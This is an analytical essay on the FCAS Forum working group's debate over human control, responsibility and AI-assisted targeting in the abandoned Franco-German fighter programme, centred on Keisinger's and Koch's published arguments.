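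The demonstrator only partly avoided the problem of secrecy. Members could discuss an invented mission against a known Russian air defence system without seeing classified plans, but this also kept their discussion removed from the real specifications. Even so, Ueberschär thought it was right to set up the group, and that its best opportunity was to provoke a critical public debate. She was still taking part in March 2023. To their credit, the organisers put her paper on their own website.

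Marischka (2023) criticized the working group in *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, a study for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an antimilitarist association in Tübingen. He accepted that the group seriously wanted to keep people involved in decisions to kill. But he doubted that it could prevail if this meant giving up a tactical advantage, and asked why France and Spain should accept a design that might lose in combat and on the export market. He also criticized the group for largely ignoring the growing autonomy of AI in electronic warfare, an omission he thought serious because France also wanted the fighter to carry nuclear weapons. He added that the group had barely discussed whether a person must approve attacks on enemy systems that appear to be uncrewed. Koch had touched on both subjects in October 2020, but neither has its own item on the published agendas.

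Marischka's most serious charge was that the group harmed efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. He thought it was working to define human control broadly and such weapons narrowly, so that few systems would fall under a ban. As evidence he cited the newspaper article by Bossong, Rieks and Koch, who had called the term "autonomous weapons systems" deliberately misleading. This is fair criticism of the three, but Keisinger did not sign that article, and the group had no common position on the question. Ueberschär wanted Germany to press for preventive regulation, and members from the Foreign Office were negotiating on it at the UN.

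### After March 2023

The group's list of meetings ends on 31 March 2023. It may have met later without publishing anything, but that would have broken its own rule of openness. Keisinger's job as campaign manager also ended in 2023, and it is unclear who, if anyone, took over his part in the group. The FCAS Forum home page, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*, still listed him as campaign manager and contact in May 2026, a year after he had moved to the port operators' association.

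On 8 June 2026 Germany and France gave up the joint fighter. In *ILA 2026*, a report from the Berlin air show, Warnes (2026) attributed the break to years of disagreement between Airbus and Dassault, which wanted to lead the project. In *Perspektiven und Zukunft des Future Combat Air System*, Zerbin and Nolte, two members of parliament from the right-wing AfD, also pointed to France's wish for an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier. Wagner, who is as critical of the programme as Marischka, had written in March that neither ethical concerns nor German export rules explained its approaching failure.

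Two days after the break, Airbus told the news agency AFP that it was leading "Team Gen 6", an alliance of eight companies that was due to hold a signing ceremony at the air show the next day. The alliance hoped to build a new fighter in place of the joint one, according to AFP's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* (2026).

The fate of the rest of FCAS is less clear. AFP described the whole programme as abandoned, while Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026) and the AfD members referred to the end of the fighter. A DGAP policy brief lists seven parts of the common weapon system, including the drones, the combat cloud and the sensors. Each country also had a national FCAS programme.

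The working group had concentrated on how software finds targets and how a person checks the result. Both questions arise for any of those parts and for a new German fighter. But the group never published an agreed set of requirements, so engineers who wanted to use its work would have to write their own from the demonstrator, the white paper and the minutes.

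## Responsibility, human control and AI in weapons: Keisinger's published arguments

Keisinger and Koch argued in *Defence and responsibility* that a machine could make some decisions in combat while people remained responsible for them. The article appeared in April 2020 in *Behörden Spiegel*, a newspaper for the German public sector. It is uncertain how much of the reasoning came from Keisinger. Koch reused the article's closing thought almost word for word in his own contribution to a Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung anthology, and presented several of the same ideas in a talk in October 2020.

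### The terms of the debate

A human is in the loop when a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. The loop is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that military planners use to describe combat. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by Azzano, Boria and colleagues, defines the term more strictly: the person must both decide and act. It contrasts this with a human on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene, and a human out of the loop, who cannot. Keisinger was one of the paper's nine authors, although it describes them as a group of Airbus engineers.

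Meaningful human control is a standard for how well a person understands and directs the weapon. Kunkel (2021), in *Autoregulative Waffensysteme*, traced the term to the campaign group Article 36. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes defined it by excluding two cases: a machine that uses force without any human control, and a person who presses a fire button at a computer's prompt without understanding the situation. Sauer, writing as a member of the working group in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, defined it by what it requires. A person must be able to foresee the weapon's effects and manage the weapon at any time, and investigators must be able to trace those effects back to that person.

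Engineers use "autonomy" to mean a high degree of automation, in which a system performs even a complex task without help. In philosophy, an autonomous being sets its own moral laws. Kunkel, a theologian, feared that people who called machines autonomous would hand them decisions that machines cannot sensibly make. She preferred "autoregulation", which is what a thermostat does when it maintains a temperature someone else has chosen.

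According to the FCAS Forum minutes, speakers at the March 2023 meeting distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones such as FCAS. Sauer thought that attempts to separate the two had never helped regulators, because almost every weapon would soon be able to select and attack targets by itself at the press of a button. He wanted to ask which of these two functions a person performs, and in what circumstances.

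Ethics by design means turning ethical and legal principles into technical requirements from the start of development. At a meeting in October 2020, Koch gave the example of a Fraunhofer FKIE project with reconnaissance and combat drones. Engineers had built the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, into the software. Thomas Grohs wondered at the same meeting whether designers could add deliberate interruptions to make an operator reconsider a decision. A real system would probably need both methods, because some legal duties, such as weighing civilian harm against military advantage, are hard to reduce to a rule.

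### The case for automated decisions

Keisinger and Koch started from the rule in Germany's 2016 Military Aviation Strategy that the armed forces may use weapons only under human control. They wrote that FCAS would be no exception and that human decisions would remain central in every mission they could imagine. Few people in Germany would dispute the rule, but it means little until someone specifies how much a person must know and do. A weak version would allow someone to press a button without understanding why. The working group publicly promised a strong version, aiming to guarantee that a responsible human operator had full control of the system "at all times and whatever the circumstances", according to Defense Mirror's *Franco-German FCAS Sets Up Expert Commission For Responsible Use of Technologies*.

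That promise is hard to reconcile with the two men's next argument, that automated defences can be justified because people are sometimes too slow to react or have too much data to take in. The argument is convincing for missile defence. Sauer's example was a frigate on the high seas that defends itself automatically against hypersonic cruise missiles. No sailor could approve each shot in time, but the crew can decide when to switch the system on, and civilians do not normally approach a ship at that speed.

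Participants in March 2023 also cited the Patriot air defence system, which they thought had used highly automated functions for thirty years "without raising any significant questions". This was too generous, because Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the Iraq war of 2003, killing three airmen. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

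FCAS was also meant to attack ground targets, where the argument from speed is weaker because an attacker can often choose when to strike. Sauer contrasted the frigate with infantry in a town who use a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles until it finds a target. In the infantry's case, he thought a person must select the target and decide to attack it, for ethical and legal reasons.

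Automation also creates some of the time pressure it is supposed to relieve. Sauer compared the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and bring down a stock market before anyone can step in. Weapons that reacted to one another in this way could start a "flash war". Azzano and colleagues, Keisinger among them, likewise warned that faster decisions might escalate a fight, because each side would see its window of opportunity shrinking.

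Even so, Keisinger and Koch concluded that an automated decision can be justifiable if it follows rules that people have made. As conditions, they said that someone must assess whether the rules suit the purpose of the particular mission and are ethically defensible. Users, such as pilots, must also know the parameters behind the rules and have good reason to trust the system.

A rule can meet these conditions and still produce the wrong result. Kunkel described the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that dives onto the source of a particular radio signal, usually an air-defence site. It cannot readily detect whether the signal comes from a military base, a house or a hospital. The programmers meant it to hit air defences, and the commander who launched it may have had no reason to expect it to hit a hospital. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that such weapons create a responsibility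 gap. A court could punish the programmer, the commander or the soldier, but each would be held responsible for something outside their control.

A related question came up in March 2023 about who is responsible when the humans in the loop make mistakes. According to the minutes, investigations would follow, since a failure could occur anywhere in the chain of command, and responsible systems were possible as long as people had proper guidance and the will to "endure unavoidable errors". An investigation may find a negligent officer, but it does not help when everyone has followed a reasonable procedure and the system has still killed civilians.

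Keisinger and Koch could have given a better answer by arguing that a commander should be answerable in advance for every automated attack he authorises, as he already is for artillery fire. That would be fair only if he could foresee roughly what the system would do, so the dispute about responsibility depends largely on how predictable the software is.

According to the FCAS Forum minutes of October 2020, Franz-Josef Overbeck, the Catholic bishop for the German armed forces, said that the human decision-maker could easily disappear behind an autonomous system and that, if full autonomy were ever possible, nobody would feel responsible for the killing. A better chain of command would not remove this worry, which was about conscience as much as law, because a commander who is legally liable may still feel that the machine made the choice.

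Kunkel also discussed two opposing arguments about conscience. Alex Leveringhaus argued that a soldier can spare a legitimate target out of pity, whereas a machine attacks unless someone reprograms it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had earlier defended such weapons by arguing that a machine also has no anger or fear, and could let a possible threat come closer before firing because it has no life of its own to protect. Both can be right, since Arkin was concerned with preventing wrongful killing and Leveringhaus with the freedom to refrain from lawful killing. Keisinger and Koch discussed neither point. They wrote about human judgement mainly as something that technology should inform and relieve of complexity.

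### Why responsibility came before the loop

The two men's most distinctive conclusion from these steps was that responsibility is "more fundamental" than having a human in or on the loop. They quoted Wolf von Baudissin, the general whose ideas shaped the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Baudissin thought high-technology combat required many people lower down the ranks to recognise and accept their responsibility.

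Asking who can answer for a decision is a better test of human control than asking who pressed the button. A pilot who approves every suggestion without thinking is in the loop but contributes nothing, while the frigate's crew may have real control without approving each shot.

Responsibility cannot replace control, because nobody can fairly answer for an attack that they could neither foresee nor prevent. Keisinger and Koch seem to have recognised this, since they also demanded that meaningful human control be "fully ensured at all times". They thought people could exercise this control partly by deciding whether to use a system and how to configure it beforehand. In practice this moves much of the control from the cockpit to mission preparation, which involves engineers, lawyers, planners and commanders. The more people share in the preparation, the more easily each can regard the result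 as someone else's decision.

The kind of trust a pilot has also matters. An article in a 2019 special issue on FCAS from the defence publisher cpm warned that users might voluntarily submit to an AI, accept its suggestions uncritically and inwardly refuse to bear responsibility. It proposed training users to stay vigilant and letting them ask the system for its reasons. Keisinger and Koch wanted to give pilots the knowledge to trust an automated system, but that knowledge should also enable them to distrust it.

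In his October 2020 talk, Koch said people would often have no time to react manually to fast autonomous weapons, and asked whether engineers could delegate more to a machine that fights other machines than to one that fights people. That distinction would have made the joint argument more precise. If the April article had defended automated decisions only for stopping incoming missiles and drones, most of the objections would have been much weaker.

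### The other articles of 2020

In their second joint article, on FCAS and European defence, Keisinger and Koch asked how an automated decision could remain a human one and which role people must never give up. They did not name such a role, but hoped the debate would produce a general method, which could give future European arms projects a common foundation of values.

FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence*, the working group's joint statement of November 2020, contains the same question in almost the same words. Keisinger and Sauer both signed it. The signatories wanted to hold the debate "on the premise that the debate will not weaken our capabilities". This is a strange premise for an ethical inquiry, because it excluded from the start any conclusion that FCAS should do without a useful form of automation. It may have reassured the ministries and the air force, but it also gave critics a reason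 to doubt that the group could ever recommend giving something up.

Koch and Keisinger wrote a third article, "Verantwortung als Designprinzip" ("Responsibility as a design principle"), for the journal *Wehrtechnik*. FCAS Forum's *Articles & Interviews* describes it as an opinion piece on responsibility and the design criteria for FCAS. Koch used the same phrase in his October talk, where he argued that only free beings can bear responsibility. A designer who follows this principle tries to build the machine so that its user, rather than the machine itself, can be responsible.

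### Trucks, seconds and 131 questions

The working group's AI demonstrator tested this idea. Engineers built it, and Keisinger had no known part in that work. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021), Airbus commissioned it from the institute and the firm DMI Solutions. Former fighter pilots were to help, and pilots would search for targets in a simulation using explainable AI, which shows users the reasons for its results.

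In the scenario, software looks for enemy air-defence vehicles, which are heavy four-axle trucks that it can mistake for construction vehicles. Koch and Grohs added that the area might contain many similar civilian trucks, as well as trucks belonging to the pilot's own side. The designers gave the machine the task of finding and sorting many possible targets and left the ambiguous cases for the person to resolve.

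A made-up example shows why those cases matter. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 heavy trucks in an area are air-defence vehicles. The software finds all 10 but also misidentifies one per cent of the other 990, so it flags about 20 trucks, half of which are harmless. Although the software is right 99 per cent of the time, the operator could not tell which of the flagged trucks were harmless without further information and time to use it.

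The first sketch of the scenario allowed about 30 seconds for a decision. According to the FCAS Forum minutes of April 2021, one participant called this very unrealistic in an aircraft, where pilots usually have 3 to 5 seconds. The Patriot crew of 2003 had far longer and still made the wrong decision. In 3 seconds a pilot can hardly do more than confirm what the screen shows, which is close to the button-pressing that Roff and Moyes refused to count as control.

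The engineering answer was to design the system to give the operator more time. Satellites and other sensors could collect information earlier, and software could process it before the pilot had to decide. FCAS would also do much of the flying itself, so the pilot could concentrate on other things. This works well for targets that aircraft can watch in advance, but less well for threats that appear suddenly. One participant thought it unlikely that a pilot could ever give a development on the ground five minutes of undivided attention.

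Commanders might also use the time the software saves to attack sooner rather than to give the pilot longer to think. Azzano and colleagues noted that the system's future customers placed strong emphasis on faster decisions. The design makes longer thought possible, but only orders and training can ensure that the pilot gets the extra time.

The European Union checklist that Azzano and colleagues tried out has 131 questions in seven chapters. Its questions include whether developers regularly check that users understand the system's decisions, and whether outsiders can audit it. Azzano and colleagues applied two chapters, on transparency and accountability, to one of eight possible uses of AI in FCAS, the detection and identification of targets. They found about 90 per cent of the questions applicable. The accompanying slides, FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), therefore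 describe the list as "partially applied".

This first assessment did not establish whether FCAS could satisfactorily answer the questions that applied to it. The authors also left the chapter on human agency and oversight for later, although they reported that the working group's members had raised human control more than any other point. The paper found some readers outside Germany, and the European Defence Agency's *TAID White Paper* (2025) gives it its own section, alongside the OECD's AI principles.

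Azzano and colleagues predicted that individual functions would "almost inevitably converge towards more and more autonomy", but they thought Europe could still keep the whole system under the control of an informed and accountable operator. If they were right about the trend, approving a design at the start of the programme would not be enough. Someone would have to check after every upgrade whether the operator still had a real decision to make.

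### The warning of December 2025

Keisinger opened his article of 8 December 2025, *The illusion of clean high-tech warfare*, by claiming that the debate about AI in weapons neglects the historical truth that new technologies make war more lethal and increase casualties. He added that the illusion of a clean, high-tech war obscures the fact that these systems are designed to kill people.

This does not contradict what he had written with Koch. They had never promised a war with fewer deaths, and a person can be fully responsible for a decision that kills many people. But the April article and the one on European defence refer to missions, capabilities and the protection of sovereignty, and do not mention killing. The 2025 article adds to them by making explicit that the responsibility is for killing.

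It also makes the earlier argument harder to defend. Keisinger and Koch had claimed that FCAS would be pointless without a high degree of automation. If new military technology tends to cause more deaths, the decision whether to build the system should take those deaths into account, which Keisinger and Koch had not done. Koch moved in a different direction. An interview with him and the retired general Ansgar Rieks in *Ethics and Armed Forces* is headlined "If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act in an ...". This makes superior technology a condition of acting ethically, whereas Keisinger was warning against too much enthusiasm for it.

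Keisinger warned against enthusiasm for military AI, and there was plenty of it. In 2026 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* called for more AI in the Bundeswehr and argued that slow decision cycles and a lack of AI-supported planning were delaying decisions. Keisinger's complaint about the debate also has some academic support. In *A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence*, Weber observed that people had concentrated on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control, while the consequences of military AI had long received little attention.

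His claim is too strong as a general law of history, because more lethal weapons do not necessarily cause more casualties. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy calculated that weapons had become vastly more lethal since antiquity, while the share of an army lost in a day of battle had tended to fall, because soldiers spread out and took cover. Mass killing does not require advanced weapons either. In October 2020, Nora Bossong reminded the working group of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which the killers relied heavily on machetes. Ben Hodges told the group in 2023 that precision is better than mass in the long run. If he is right, an army with accurate weapons can win with fewer shots and hit fewer civilians.

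The First World War is the obvious evidence for Keisinger's view. Machine guns and modern artillery killed on a scale that few Europeans had expected, after a century in which many had come to believe that war could be contained. In a recent case involving AI, Marischka reports that the Israeli armed forces apparently used AI systems to designate tens of thousands of targets for air strikes in the first months of the war in Gaza. One of these systems, Lavender, apparently identified up to 35,000 people as suspected militants. Marischka writes for an antimilitarist association, and the number of targets does not prove how many people died because of the software. But it does suggest how AI could increase casualties even if each weapon were accurate.

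If precision halves the deaths per strike but faster targeting triples the number of strikes, total deaths rise by half. Keisinger's warning is most persuasive in this form. The conditions he and Koch set in 2020 (a sound rule, an informed user and a person who can answer for the result) apply to single decisions. An air force could meet all of them in every strike and still kill more people than before, because it could strike more often.
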